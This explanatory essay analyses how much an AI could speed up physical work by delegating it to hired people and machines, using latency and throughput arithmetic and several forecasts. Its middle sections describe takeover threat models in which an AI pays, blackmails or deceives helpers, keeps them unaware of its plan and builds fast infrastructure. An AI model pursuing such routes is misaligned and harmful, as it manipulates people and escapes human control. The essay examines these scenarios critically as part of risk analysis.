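# How an AI could speed up physical work by delegating it to people and machines

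## What slows an AI in the physical world

The most widely used AI systems today, large language models, take in and produce text, images or sound. With access to a computer, such a model can work as an AI agent, a program that sends messages, fills in forms, spends money and pursues a task over many steps without a person approving each one. It cannot carry a parcel across town, pour a reagent into a flask or bolt a machine to a factory floor, but it can pay someone else to do these things. People disagree about how much sooner the work then gets done, partly because they measure different things.

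AI agents can already hire people for short jobs through RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes an artist who used the site to pay someone $70 to stand in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign about being hired by an AI. It also describes a listing in Porto that paid €9 for walking slowly in circles outside the city hall for ten minutes. Semafor mentions an agent that was helping to run a convention and paid a person to deliver beer when supplies ran low. RentAHuman's founder told Pérez Colomé that most listings on the site still come from people. The jobs are tiny and some are silly, but they involve the same steps as larger ones.

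### The terms

A *physical bottleneck* is a step in which somebody or something has to move, make, grow or measure matter, so faster thinking does not shorten it. The Budapest job is a nearly pure example, because the task was to stand there for two hours, which would take two hours under any manager.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, presents a broader version of the idea in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines an AI with no body that takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and that can direct people, order materials and control laboratory equipment. He argues that even this AI would be limited by "the speed of the outside world". Cells and animals develop at their own rate, and experiments often have to run in sequence because each builds on the result of the last. A large project may therefore have a minimum duration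 that more intelligence can't reduce. Amodei also lists anything that involves communicating with people as slow, so an AI that hires a person to get around one bottleneck still has to wait on that communication.

An AI can get around some bottlenecks in the long run. Amodei suggests that it might develop ways to learn from cells in a dish what today requires a live animal. Developing these methods would also take time.

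*Delegation* means giving a task to another party, human or machine, to carry out. The party that sets the task and receives the result is the *principal*, here usually the AI. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a paper from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue that besides dividing up a job, delegation involves passing on authority and responsibility, matching the task to somebody able to do it, and watching progress and adjusting. Economists add the principal-agent problem, in which the person who does the work has motives of their own and may hold back information or cut corners. The time spent recruiting, instructing, checking and correcting workers is called *coordination overhead*.

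*Subcontracting* is delegation for pay, in which the contractor does the work and may pass parts of it on. The contractor need not be human. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) notes that AI agents on the new online job markets can run continuously, exist in many copies and sometimes subcontract work themselves. Each additional contractor needs instructions and checking, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that small misunderstandings of what the principal meant can pass down a long delegation chain when nobody in it questions the request.

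*Latency* is the calendar time from the decision to do a job until its result is ready. *Throughput* is the number of jobs finished per unit of time. Adding workers can raise throughput without reducing latency. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, counted 303 listings on RentAHuman with a total of 12,049 places for workers, because a single listing for a social-media chore could offer 500 places. Five hundred people can do 500 such chores in the time one person takes to do one, but each chore still takes just as long.

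Finally, an AI's *effective speed of action* is how soon, in calendar time, its decision produces the intended physical result, compared with a stated baseline. A courier who arrives quickly with the wrong parcel has not produced the intended result.

### Faster than what?

The baseline in that last definition matters more than it may seem. Comparing an AI that hires people with the same AI acting alone is a poor measure of speed, because an AI with no body, robot or helper never delivers the parcel. Its latency is infinite, so any delegation, however clumsy, is infinitely faster. The comparison does show a change in what the AI can do. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a paper about criminal liability, states that by hiring people, an agent gains human physical abilities, such as driving a car, moving objects and dealing with others face to face. That claim doesn't cover how fast the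 agent gets any of this done.

An AI that uses only robots it controls makes a better baseline, because such an AI can sometimes do the job. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) point out in *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note from Forethought, that even after a perfect humanoid robot is developed, factories will need years to produce millions of them; the world's stock of robots last took six years to double. Billions of people are already available, so hiring them may bring the result forward by years for any job that existing robots cannot do. For a job that a machine already does on command, such as moving liquid between test tubes in an automated laboratory, finding a person could well be slower. People's advantage also shrinks as robots spread, so any estimate of the gain would need to specify a date.

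The most demanding comparison for an AI is with a human organisation that does the same job. A courier firm already has phones, vans and staff on shift, so finding workers gives the AI no advantage over it. The AI's advantage is limited to what it does faster or better than the firm's managers, who already use software. Tomašev and colleagues note that software in ride-hailing and logistics already assigns jobs to workers and puts them in order, so the baseline includes part of what an AI manager might offer.

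This third baseline is the right one for judging whether AI speeds up physical work. The robots-only baseline is useful for estimating how much an AI would lose if nobody agreed to work for it.

### Where the time goes

The latency of one delegated task is a sum:

latency = planning + recruiting + instructing + physical work + checking + rework

Planning is thinking, and an AI that thinks 100 times faster plans in a hundredth of the time. (It might also plan better, which is a separate advantage and can shorten the other terms.)

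An AI can speed up only part of recruiting. It can write an advertisement and read a thousand profiles in moments, but a person still has to notice the offer, decide to take it and get free from other commitments. The AI's speed doesn't shorten any of these steps. A request to collect a package in San Francisco for $40 sat undone for days, according to Teletica's *Nuevo sitio web permite a la IA alquilar trabajadores humanos* (2026). If the trip would have taken an hour or two, nearly all of the delay was waiting.

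An AI can write instructions at its own speed, but the worker reads, listens and asks questions at theirs. Rushing the instructions can also backfire, because a principal who knows far more than the worker tends to assume knowledge the worker lacks and leave things out. Tomašev and colleagues take this warning from studies of aviation and medicine.

Physical work does not respond to faster thinking. Better thinking may help, by choosing a shorter route or a method with fewer steps.

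How long it takes to check a task depends on the evidence. RentAHuman asks whoever posts a task to specify in advance what proof the worker must send back, and holds the payment until the poster approves it. An AI can inspect a photograph almost instantly, but if the photograph is inconclusive, someone has to go and look, which adds the delay of a second physical job.

People forget to count rework when they estimate how long physical work will take. If a fraction *p* of attempts fail, and each new attempt has the same chance of failing, the average number of attempts is 1/(1 − *p*). If one attempt in five fails, a job takes 1.25 attempts on average. An AI can lower *p* by giving clear instructions and choosing workers well, but not by thinking faster.

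### An invented errand

This example uses invented figures to show how the sum works. Somebody needs a document from an office across town. A human manager spends 30 minutes planning the errand, waits 120 minutes for a worker to accept it, waits another 60 while the worker fetches the document, and spends 10 minutes checking it. The instructions fit into the advertisement and nothing goes wrong, so instructing and rework take no time. The AI plans and checks 100 times faster, the top of Amodei's range. The human and the AI may each also have a worker on call, whom they can engage in 5 minutes.

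| Minutes | Manager, open advertisement | AI, open advertisement | Manager, worker on call | AI, worker on call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 30 | 0.3 | 30 | 0.3 |
| Recruiting | 120 | 120 | 5 | 5 |
| Physical work | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Checking | 10 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| **Total** | **220** | **180.4** | **105** | **65.4** |

With an open advertisement, an AI that thinks a hundred times faster than the original manager finishes the job in 180.4 minutes instead of 220, which is 1.2 times faster. Making the AI a million times faster would hardly change this, because waiting and walking already take 180 minutes. With the worker on call, the AI needs 65.4 minutes, which is 3.4 times faster than the original manager.

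However, the 3.4-fold advantage compares an AI that has a worker standing by with a manager who has none. With the same worker, the manager would finish the errand in 105 minutes, so the AI's own advantage is 1.6-fold. The other factor, 2.1, came from having a worker ready. Whether to credit the AI with it depends on whether an AI can pay a pool of workers to wait more cheaply, or in more places, than a human firm can.

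If one attempt in five fails, and the AI notices each failure and engages the worker again, the average rises from 65.4 minutes to about 82. The extra 16 minutes are about 40 times as long as the 24 seconds the AI spends thinking about the whole errand, so it would save more time by being more careful than by thinking faster.

The AI's advantage is much larger in throughput. A manager who gives each errand 40 minutes of attention can handle 12 in an eight-hour day. At 0.4 minutes each, the AI can handle 1,200, provided that about 150 workers are out on errands at any moment. The AI is therefore 100 times better than the manager in throughput but, with an open advertisement, 1.2 times better in the time it takes to finish one errand. This errand could support both the claim that AI will speed up physical work a hundredfold and the claim that it will barely speed it up at all.

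The errand also contains rather little thinking, and other projects contain more. If thinking takes up a share *f* of the original time, and the AI does it *s* times faster, the gain in latency is

gain = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

which computer engineers know as Amdahl's law. For the errand with an open advertisement, *f* is 18 percent. For a project that is 90 percent thinking, an AI 100 times faster would bring a gain of about 9. Amodei believes that much of biology is closer to the second case than it looks. His example is CRISPR, the gene-editing technique: biologists had known the underlying bacterial immune system since the 1980s, and another 25 years went by before anyone realised that it could serve to edit genes. If all that was missing was the idea, a faster thinker might have saved most of those years. A sceptic can reply that some of them went into experiments that had to come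 first. The value of *f* for real projects is hard to read off from history, and a good part of the disagreement over speed is a disagreement about it.

### Three views

According to Semafor, AI safety activists argue that lacking a body gives little protection against a dangerous AI, because the AI can pay people to act for it. In AI-directed human labour, an AI plans physical work and tells people what to do. Davidson and Hadshar expect this to raise physical output perhaps tenfold before it reaches the limits of how efficiently humans can work. Their estimate concerns the overall rate of output, not how long any one job takes. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design.

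These views differ on five points, most of which correspond to terms in the sum. The first two are how quickly an AI can find people who will take the job, and how well it can direct them so that they do the work properly the first time. The third is how far many workers can divide one job, since ten couriers can't fetch a single document any faster than one can. The fourth is how much of the work robots, automated laboratories and other AI agents can take over. The fifth is consent, because if people refuse to work for an AI, or the law forbids them to, the latency becomes infinite again.

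## The view that recruited people remove the physical limit

Some writers think that a very capable AI would need only a handful of helpers, for perhaps a week, before the speed of human hands stopped limiting its work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued this in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Later writers agree that an AI can do without a body, but they give different reasons, some of which offer little support for his claim about speed.

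### Yudkowsky's week

Yudkowsky notes that the fastest nerve fibres carry signals at 150 metres per second, about half a millionth of the speed of light. He concludes that physics would allow a brain that computes a million times faster than a human one. Such a brain would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. This is a claim about what is possible, and Amodei's range of 10 to 100 times is much lower.

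Yudkowsky argues that a fast AI would see human helpers as slow arms, needed only until it had better ones. He calls it a failure of imagination to object that the AI would still have to wait for people to carry out its orders. In his thought experiment, human civilisation is locked in a box and can touch the outside world only with mechanical arms that move a few thousandths of a millimetre per second. Rather than do everything with those arms, the people inside would put all their ingenuity into finding the shortest series of arm movements that ended in faster arms.

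In Yudkowsky's example of a short series of steps, the AI works out how to design molecules that do mechanical work. It orders the ingredients online from commercial laboratories and uses payment, blackmail or deception to get one person to receive the parcels and combine the contents as instructed. The result is a crude molecular machine that helps to build a better one, and so on, until the AI has what Yudkowsky calls "rapid infrastructure", equipment that can act on the outside world quickly and on a large scale. He guesses that this might take about a week.

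The AI spends nearly all of that week waiting. Some laboratories at the time boasted of a 72-hour turnaround, and at a millionfold speed-up those three days would feel to the AI like more than 8,000 years. An even faster AI would therefore barely shorten the week. The total stays at a week because people only have to fill an order, deliver it and mix the contents of the parcels.

After that, people are no longer part of the process. Yudkowsky cites an analysis by the engineer Eric Drexler of molecular manipulators that would complete more than a million operations per second. Nobody has built one, but if an AI had them, human working speed would have limited it only for the first week. This scenario differs from one in which an AI manages a large human workforce for years.

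Yudkowsky acknowledges that the example is speculative. He warns that each added detail makes a story more convincing but less likely to be true, and he writes of the better routes a superintelligence might find, "I do not know. I am not that smart." He defends the broader claim that some short route exists, and that an AI that found one route blocked would look for another.

### Later versions of the argument

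The blogger Scott Alexander made the case for a general audience in his *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016). He argues that a lone superintelligence would have a civilisation around it, full of people to persuade and machines to use. He contrasts this with a human dropped among lions with no tools, who would have no such help and would be torn to pieces. Alexander treats persuasion as a skill like any other, one at which a superintelligence could outdo the most gifted human manipulators.

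He cites Satoshi Nakamoto, the unknown inventor of the digital currency Bitcoin, to show that someone can start with nothing but an internet connection. Nakamoto posted a design to an online forum, kept a store of the currency, and became a multibillionaire once other people adopted it. This is a good example of gaining wealth without a physical presence, but it doesn't show that it can be done quickly, because the fortune took years to grow while other people came round to the idea. Nakamoto is also a single success chosen from the many people who have posted designs to forums.

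Alexander also imagines an AI sealed in a cave, with no internet connection and only carefully trained guards to talk to. To get any use from it, the guards have to ask it for something, such as a cure for cancer. They then manufacture whatever chemical it describes and inject it into millions of people. The AI doesn't have to recruit anyone, because people supply the labour, factories and money to get a result they want.

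In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, supposes that there are a great many AIs, each with only about the abilities of a skilled person working remotely. He does not assume superintelligence. Developing such an AI might take 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and running one copy might take 10¹⁴ per second. The same amount of computation used in development could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, which is enough to run about 300 million copies for a year each. That many copies would be over a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google.

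Karnofsky asks the reader to imagine a population of that size, all highly skilled, living on another planet and trying to bring down human civilisation over the internet. They could trade on financial markets, sign contracts digitally and wire money to whoever did the physical work. They could also win human allies through deception, threats or honest offers. He thinks anyone who would worry about those people should also worry about AIs without bodies. He gives no timescale comparable to Yudkowsky's week, and says it is hard to tell how quickly such AIs could develop new technologies.

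Yudkowsky returned to the subject with Nate Soares in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They note in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, on the book's website, that crime bosses have run their empires from prison, and that an AI could get help by paying, blackmailing or tricking people, "or even just asking". They also cite some recent cases. When OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT known for flattering its users, many users demanded it back. AI systems planned a storytelling event and invited people to it. Another AI caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that did not exist.

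These cases make it plausible that an AI can get people to do things. None of them involved careful work to a specification, and in the parade case people simply believed a false announcement. The page also suggests that an AI could take over robots, either by hacking them or because a company put it in charge of them. But Yudkowsky and Soares say a superintelligence might not need robots, and might perhaps need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory.

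Alexander reviewed the book on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, and found this part of the debate out of date. He recalls that twenty years ago, sceptics insisted nobody would ever connect an AI to a factory, and people who worried about AI answered with ingenious stories about hacking. He now thinks the only reasonable answer is "lol", because investors will compete to build automated factories for AI to run. He may well be right that AIs will have access to factories, but somebody has to build them first, which takes much longer than a week.

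### The argument as a list of premises

The different versions share most of one chain of reasoning:

1. An AI can earn money, or get it in some other way.
2. Some people will work for it.
3. Each of them needs to know only a part of the plan.
4. A good enough plan needs few physical steps.
5. Therefore a few helpers are enough.

People earn their living online without ever meeting a client, and an AI that did the same work as well could charge for it. How much money it would need depends on the plan, but paying one helper and a few laboratory bills would take far less than Nakamoto's billions.

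Early evidence from sites such as RentAHuman suggests that some people would work for an AI. With billions of people to ask, almost any offer will find someone willing to accept it. But to remove the physical limit, the AI must recruit people who can do the work required. Someone who can work in a biology laboratory, and has access to one, is much harder to find than someone who will hold up a sign in a square.

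It is also normal for a worker to know only part of a plan. A courier seldom knows what is in a parcel, and a laboratory can fill an order without knowing what the customer hopes to discover. But an AI that withholds the purpose of a task from its helpers will get lower-quality work. A helper who doesn't know what a mixture is for cannot tell when it has come out wrong, so the AI has to foresee every mistake or accept more rework.

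The idea that a good enough plan needs few physical steps is an assumption about superintelligence, and observing people cannot confirm it. People have made some very short plans and many long ones, but history has no example of a plan made by a mind far beyond the human level, so nobody knows how much shorter the long ones could have been.

The other premises depend on this assumption more than they seem to. If the plan is short, the AI needs little money and few people, and it can be selective about whom it recruits. A long plan makes all of this harder, especially if it depends on people not knowing what they are part of. Suppose each helper has an independent 1 percent chance of wrecking the plan by walking out or talking to someone. The plan would then survive about 97 percent of the time with three helpers, but only about 5 percent of the time with 300.

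### Why speed depends on the plan

Even if all the premises hold, they show only that a few helpers are enough, and the work might still take years. One helper can plant an acorn in a few minutes, but the tree needs decades to grow. For the argument to show that the work could take a week, the plan must contain few slow steps that have to happen in sequence. If a project consists of 40 week-long steps, each dependent on the one before, it takes 40 weeks with either ten helpers or ten thousand.

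Amdahl's law treats the physical part of a job as fixed. The writers who hold the present view deny that it is, because a better thinker may find a way to do less physical work. Their position needs one more term:

gain = 1 / ((1 − *f*)/*r* + *f*/*s*)

As before, *f* is the share of the work that is thinking, and *s* is the AI's speed at it. The new term, *r*, is the factor by which the AI's plan shortens the rest of the work.

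In the errand with the open advertisement, if the AI asked the office to email a scan of the document and a clerk did so ten minutes later, the 180 minutes of waiting and walking would shrink to 10. Then *r* would be 18, and the AI would finish about 21 times faster than the original manager, instead of 1.2 times. The AI would save this time by finding a plan that needs no courier, not by making couriers faster.

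A human manager could also have asked for a scan. If the manager would have thought of it, the short cut belongs in the baseline and shouldn't be credited to the AI. An AI gets a high *r* of its own only by finding short cuts that competent people have missed. For a week to be enough in Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI would have to find an enormous one in a field where many clever people have already looked.

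This is also why Karnofsky's version, which is easier to accept, supports a weaker conclusion. Hundreds of millions of AIs with human-level skills could direct a huge amount of physical work at the same time, and some of them would no doubt find good shortcuts. But if their abilities are roughly human, there is no reason to expect any one project to need far fewer slow steps than it would at a large, well-run company. His argument makes a strong case that AIs without bodies could be powerful, but it doesn't settle whether they could finish a given project quickly.

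### Plans that depend on experiments

To choose a short plan, the AI has to know beforehand that it will work. Critics reply that nobody can know this about a new technology by thinking alone. The AI would have to try things, look at the results and try again, and each round takes time in the physical world.

*For FAI* is an online discussion of whether molecular nanotechnology is a good lead example for people worried about AI. One commenter, who designs new arrangements of atoms for a living, doubts that a lack of intelligence is all that stops people from making a molecular assembler out of a few bottles from a chemical supplier. The equation that governs the behaviour of atoms and electrons becomes much harder to solve with every particle added. The commenter compares building such a machine to making any Lego structure you please by shaking a big box of bricks while blindfolded.

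Computing speed alone might help little. If the work of an exact calculation doubles with each extra particle, a computer a million times faster can handle only 20 more particles, because 2²⁰ is about a million. Chemists use approximations instead, and then have to check against experiments whether they were accurate enough.

Biology is also hard to study because evolution kept whatever happened to work, and there is "no documentation left lying around" to explain how or why, as the chemist Derek Lowe (2023) writes in *Making Up Proteins*. Researchers have to figure that out from the results.

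Progress since 2008 partly supports both sides. The first step in Yudkowsky's scenario was to solve the problem of how proteins fold into their working shapes. DeepMind's program AlphaFold now predicts many of those shapes well without calculating the motion of every atom, so a clever method can succeed on a problem that is too hard to compute exactly. But AlphaFold learned from published protein structures that experimenters had spent decades measuring, so it still depended on slow physical work. A superintelligence could likewise draw on everything in the scientific literature, but not on measurements that nobody has made.

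In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares answer doubts about what thinking can achieve with a parable, which Alexander quotes in his review. Some gods are playing a game in which each sponsors a species, and the god of the early humans predicts that they will one day walk on the moon. The redwood-god objects that "You can't just think your way into orbit", because nothing in a human body produces rocket fuel. Humans got there anyway, by building what their bodies lacked. The parable is a fair reply to the claim that a mind without the right body is stuck, but it doesn't help answer how quickly such a mind could get around that limit. The human-god asks for two million years, and the engineers who finally built the rockets had many explode while they were learning how.

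Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter provides the basis for a better answer. Interactions between molecules take far less than a billionth of a second, so an experiment at that scale need not be inherently slow. Much of the delay comes from the people and deliveries involved, and an AI that knew this would try to shorten each round of experiments as well as reduce the number of rounds. The assistants with laboratory access whom he and Soares mention on the book's website could help by moving from one test to the next without waiting for a courier.

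How much this supports the speed claim depends on how many rounds of testing the work needs. The original estimate of a week leaves time for about one round, so the design has to work on the first attempt. If 98 percent of attempts fail and the AI makes them one after another, it needs 50 on average. That takes nearly a year at a week per round, or about seven weeks at a day per round. Some experiments can't be done in a day because cells have to grow or a material has to age. Even with perfectly obedient assistants, the AI would have to wait for those results or find a design that doesn't need the test.

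## The view that AI-directed people bring a large but limited gain

In Yudkowsky's scenario, people are useful to an AI for about a week. Davidson and Hadshar expect people to do physical work under AI direction throughout a stage of economic growth that ends only when there are enough capable robots to replace them. They call the overall process an industrial explosion, meaning a rapid expansion of physical production that starts once AI can do most mental work. They describe their text as a rough research note and warn that they are less confident in its methods and conclusions.

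The human stage needs little new equipment. Workers carry phones or other devices with cameras and microphones, and an AI follows each worker's actions and gives advice on the spot. With everyone's recordings, the AI can also find where a factory or a whole industry wastes effort and redesign the process. On a complicated project, it can track many people in different places and change the plan as they work. Because only the AI's thinking has to improve, Davidson and Hadshar expect this stage to come before fully automated factories. They think it could in principle spread quickly, depending on regulation and how readily people adapt.

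Many of these workers would come from desk jobs that AI had taken over. Davidson and Hadshar don't claim that this would be good, and they note that workers might lose some freedom for the sake of higher output.

### How the estimate reaches ten

Davidson and Hadshar multiply the gains from workers becoming better at their jobs, organisations running better, and more people doing manual work. The table shows their figures beside the lowest and highest values in the data they cite. The products in the low and high columns are simply the values in each column multiplied together.

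| Gain | Low end of the data | Davidson and Hadshar's figure | High end of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better workers | 1.6 | 2 | 1.9 |
| Better-run organisations | 1.7 | 3 | 3.7 |
| **Output per worker** | **2.7** | **6** | **7.0** |
| More manual workers | no data | 2 | no data |
| **Total output, with twice the workers** | **5.4** | **12** | **14.1** |

They round the 12 down to "about 10X".

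The figures for better workers come from two studies of how much output varies between people in the same firm. In one, which covered mostly manual jobs, a worker one standard deviation above the mean produced 1.2 times the mean. If performance follows a normal curve, a worker three standard deviations above the mean produces 1.6 times the mean, and the other study implies 1.9 times. About one worker in 740 is that good, which is the 99.87th percentile. Davidson and Hadshar give the 99.97th, but this error doesn't affect the 1.6. Their figure of 2 is slightly above both results, and they accept that an AI might make people more productive than the best of today's workers.

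They also mention that American labourers earn between $13 and $26 an hour. This is weaker evidence, because it compares the bottom of the range with the top, and an average worker has less room to improve than one at the bottom.

For organisations, Davidson and Hadshar use three papers on how much productivity varies between firms. A firm two standard deviations above the mean, about one in 44, is 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average firm. They stop at two standard deviations because an AI could quickly improve a firm's planning but would be much slower to improve its machinery without advanced robots.

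They cite no data for the number of manual workers and say only that the move from mental to manual work "could easily be another 2X".

### Do the gains multiply?

Multiplying the gains is correct only if they are separate, and they overlap somewhat. A top firm is usually good partly because it hires and trains good workers. If an AI has already made every worker as good as the best, the gain from better workers already includes that part of the firm's advantage. Top firms also tend to own better machines, which an AI can't supply by giving advice. Counting two standard deviations instead of three makes some allowance for the machines, but the size of the allowance is a guess.

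As a rough calculation, suppose that half of a top firm's threefold advantage comes from its people and machines, meaning that they multiply its output by √3, or about 1.7. Better organisation then contributes only the other factor of 1.7, and the total falls from 12 to about 7. If advice also closes only half of the gap between an average worker and an excellent one, because the rest is strength, practice or enthusiasm, the gain from better workers drops from 2 to 1.4, and the total to about 5. Output per worker would then increase by a factor of 2.4 instead of 6.

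The estimate could also be too low. A normal curve contains very few extreme performers, but in an appendix Davidson and Hadshar cite a study that measured performance in dollars and found a much longer tail. Workers one standard deviation up were worth twice the median, those two up 7 times, and those three up 25 times. If this held for manual work, the gain from better workers could be far more than a factor of 2. That is hard to believe, because nobody lays 25 times the median number of bricks, and instructions from an AI through a headset won't change that. Trials can measure how much of the ordinary gap between workers the AI can close.

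A shortage of equipment seems a more serious problem. Twice as many manual workers produce twice as much only if the newcomers have something to work with. They could use the existing machines in extra shifts, but there is a limit to how much this would add. In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving used US government data on what each industry buys from the others to calculate how fast machines and buildings could reproduce themselves if labour were free. They could grow at a rate of 0.61 a year with plants operating as they do now, and 0.85 if every plant had staff around the clock, as in a wartime mobilisation. The second rate is 39 percent higher. The comparison is loose, because a growth rate is not a level of output, but it suggests that existing factories could not turn a doubled workforce into doubled output.

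Newcomers would be more useful in trades that need few machines, such as repair or bricklaying. But building ten times as many houses takes roughly ten times as many bricks, and a kiln that already runs day and night can't make that many just because its staff get better advice.

Davidson and Hadshar themselves apply this kind of discount when they estimate how fast factories could build more factories. Together, their gains of 2 from workers and 3 from organisations would make the process 6 times faster, but they use 2 to 4 because new factories are hard to build quickly. Given the overlaps and the shortage of equipment, their evidence supports a total gain of 5 at least as well as a gain of 10, though either would change an economy enormously.

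### Ten times the output, one job at a time

Even the full tenfold gain would not make a given job finish ten times sooner. Doubling the workforce raises total output but does not make any one worker faster. Without that doubling, output per worker rises an estimated sixfold, and only some of that gain shortens a job.

A better worker shortens the physical part. Suppose an AI's advice halves the courier's hour in the invented errand from the first section, which is generous for someone crossing a town. With a worker on call, the AI would get the document in 35.4 minutes instead of 65.4, or 1.8 times as fast. With an open advertisement, it would take 150.4 minutes instead of 180.4, or 1.2 times as fast, because the two-hour wait for someone to accept the job hasn't changed.

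Better organisation can help much more if a job spends most of its time in a queue. Suppose a repair shop has 60 machines waiting or under repair and finishes 10 a week. Customers wait six weeks on average, even if each repair takes an afternoon. If AI direction lets the shop finish 30 a week while holding the same number of machines, the average wait falls to two weeks, so tripling throughput also cuts latency to a third. The wait returns to six weeks if the shop responds by taking on three times as many machines at once.

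Predicting the gain for a single job therefore requires knowing how much of its time is spent on waiting, poor organisation and the work itself. The studies behind the tenfold estimate compare the output of workers and firms, so they don't measure this.

### Hands for an AI

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-run effects of AI, described much the same stage in a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He considered what a human body contributes once AI supplies the thinking. Wheels can often replace legs, but robot hands are expensive and manufacturers make few of them. Billions of people already have hands. Someone with no training could wear a smartphone on a headset and follow instructions from an AI that was a better coach than any human.

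Shulman suggests that having AI direct people could raise productivity 5 or 10 times, an estimate similar to Davidson and Hadshar's but based on a different comparison. Average income worldwide is around $10,000 a year, while skilled workers in rich countries can earn more than $100,000. Shulman argues that if an AI provided the missing skill, people on very low wages could become about as productive as workers in rich countries.

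He calls this a "naive view" because it ignores the time needed to build new tools for the workers. That delay could remove a large part of the gain. Workers in poor countries often lack machines, good roads and reliable electricity as well as training, and an AI's instructions for driving an excavator are useful only to those who have one.

Shulman is more optimistic than Davidson and Hadshar about how much manual labour would be available. They arrive at a doubling by counting people who change jobs, while he looks at how workers spend their time. Even in an advanced factory, he says, people spend most of their day looking at things and deciding what to do. If hand movements make up about 10 percent of the work in a rich country, an AI that took over the rest could free people to do ten times as much manual labour.

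This tenfold increase should not be multiplied by the factor of 5 or 10 from better skills, because the gain from skills is largest in poor countries and the gain from using idle hands is largest in rich ones. The two gains also overlap, since a worker who no longer has to stop and think is already more productive. The full factor of ten is itself out of reach, because people can't use their hands for a whole shift without a break.

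Shulman sees AI-directed human labour as a brief stage, used mainly to build the robots that would replace it. The car industry makes over 60 million vehicles a year, and he calculates that the same mass of machinery would amount to about a billion human-sized robots. American factories took several years to convert to military production in the Second World War, but Shulman expects AI to manage a conversion to robot production much better. He thinks robots could be doing more physical work than people in less than a year.

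### Experiments under AI direction

Amodei is more concerned with research than factories. He asks how much one more unit of intelligence would help if everything else stayed the same, as economists ask about labour and capital. Extra intelligence helps little once something else is in short supply, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring pilots.

Besides the slow pace of the outside world, he lists four things that could hold back even a very intelligent AI. It may lack data, as particle physicists do when they have too few measurements to choose between many theories. Some systems are chaotic, so even an excellent forecaster can't predict them far ahead. Laws, habits and governments restrict what anyone can do, and the laws of physics set absolute limits. AI-directed people would help most with missing data, provided they had the instruments to collect it,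 but they couldn't make a chaotic system predictable or legalize a prohibited clinical trial.

Amodei imagines the AI as a virtual biologist who controls laboratory robots or tells people which experiments to run, much as the head of a laboratory directs graduate students. He estimates that major discoveries that open up new methods occur about once a year in biology and arguably account for more than half of its progress. He thinks the rate could rise tenfold or more with many more talented researchers.

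This is largely a claim about throughput, because one of Amodei's reasons is that researchers could pursue many of these discoveries at once, since most don't depend on each other. His CRISPR example is a better reason to expect shorter waits.

One reader on the forum LessWrong objected that Amodei's essay gives the bottlenecks too much weight. The reader asked how anyone could be confident that most of the bottlenecks had no way around them if AI put many times more thought into a problem than civilisation has ever put into any topic. Amodei expects intelligence to get around many of them eventually, so he and the reader disagree mainly about how soon.

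MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, try to estimate the delay. They argue that AI will probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. In their simplest model, which counts only thinking, this requires research effort to grow roughly 1,000-fold over ten years. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. Even in their conservative forecast, research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers, far more than required.

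In their account, society first moves workers, "perhaps managed by AI scientists", into running more experiments, often in parallel, and later automates the experiments with robots. Because thinking would require so few resources, an AI could devote the equivalent of millions of years of human research to choosing and designing the most useful experiments.

The tenfold allowance for physical delay is generous because it assumes that enough extra thinking can always make up for the waiting. Under Amdahl's law, a project that is one-tenth physical work can't go more than ten times faster unless the AI also shortens that work. MacAskill and Moorhouse believe it often would, by improving experiments and replacing some of them with simulations.

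They also point out that a century of progress doesn't require every field to speed up. Mathematics, computer science and other fields that rely on simulation could provide enough of it even if medicine made no progress. This is a fair argument about total progress, but gains in other fields don't help an AI that needs the result of a particular drug trial.

### When robots take over

Davidson and Hadshar expect the human stage to end because people can work only so efficiently, whereas robots can build more robots. They estimate that with today's physical technology and plentiful AI to run it, the number of robots could double in about a year (in one passage of the appendix, a few years), and that later improvements might reduce this to weeks or days. One of their calculations uses the ratio of output to capital in American manufacturing, which produces about $2.6 of value a year for every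 $5.4 of physical capital. At that rate the capital would take about two years to reproduce itself, and they expect AI management to shorten this to a year or less.

MacAskill and Moorhouse likewise expect people managed by AI to build the first sophisticated robots. They think growth would be fairly gradual during this period, but that output could later double every few years or even months.

Binder has since made the most detailed check of the robot estimate, using data on 398 sectors of the American economy. He allows for the cost of robots and computers, poorer ores, a switch away from fossil fuels, and the time needed to put up buildings. He estimates that the economy would double in nine months to 1.2 years if people reinvested everything, and in 1.2 to 2.2 years if they consumed part of the output. In May 2026 he made his assumptions about robots and computing more realistic, which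 lowered the growth rates moderately. In August, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) still put the doubling time at roughly a year.

These figures don't test the tenfold gain from AI-directed people, because Binder assumes from the start that machines do all the work. But they suggest that people might remain important for longer than Shulman expects. The present American economy has too many services and too little heavy industry to grow at the maximum rate, and Binder finds that shifting the balance would take several years. He assumes no technological progress beyond automation, while Shulman expects AI and mass production to cut the cost of robots tenfold or more, which could explain much of the difference. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast from January 2026, Davidson and MacAskill still place AI-directed human labour before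 the robot stage.

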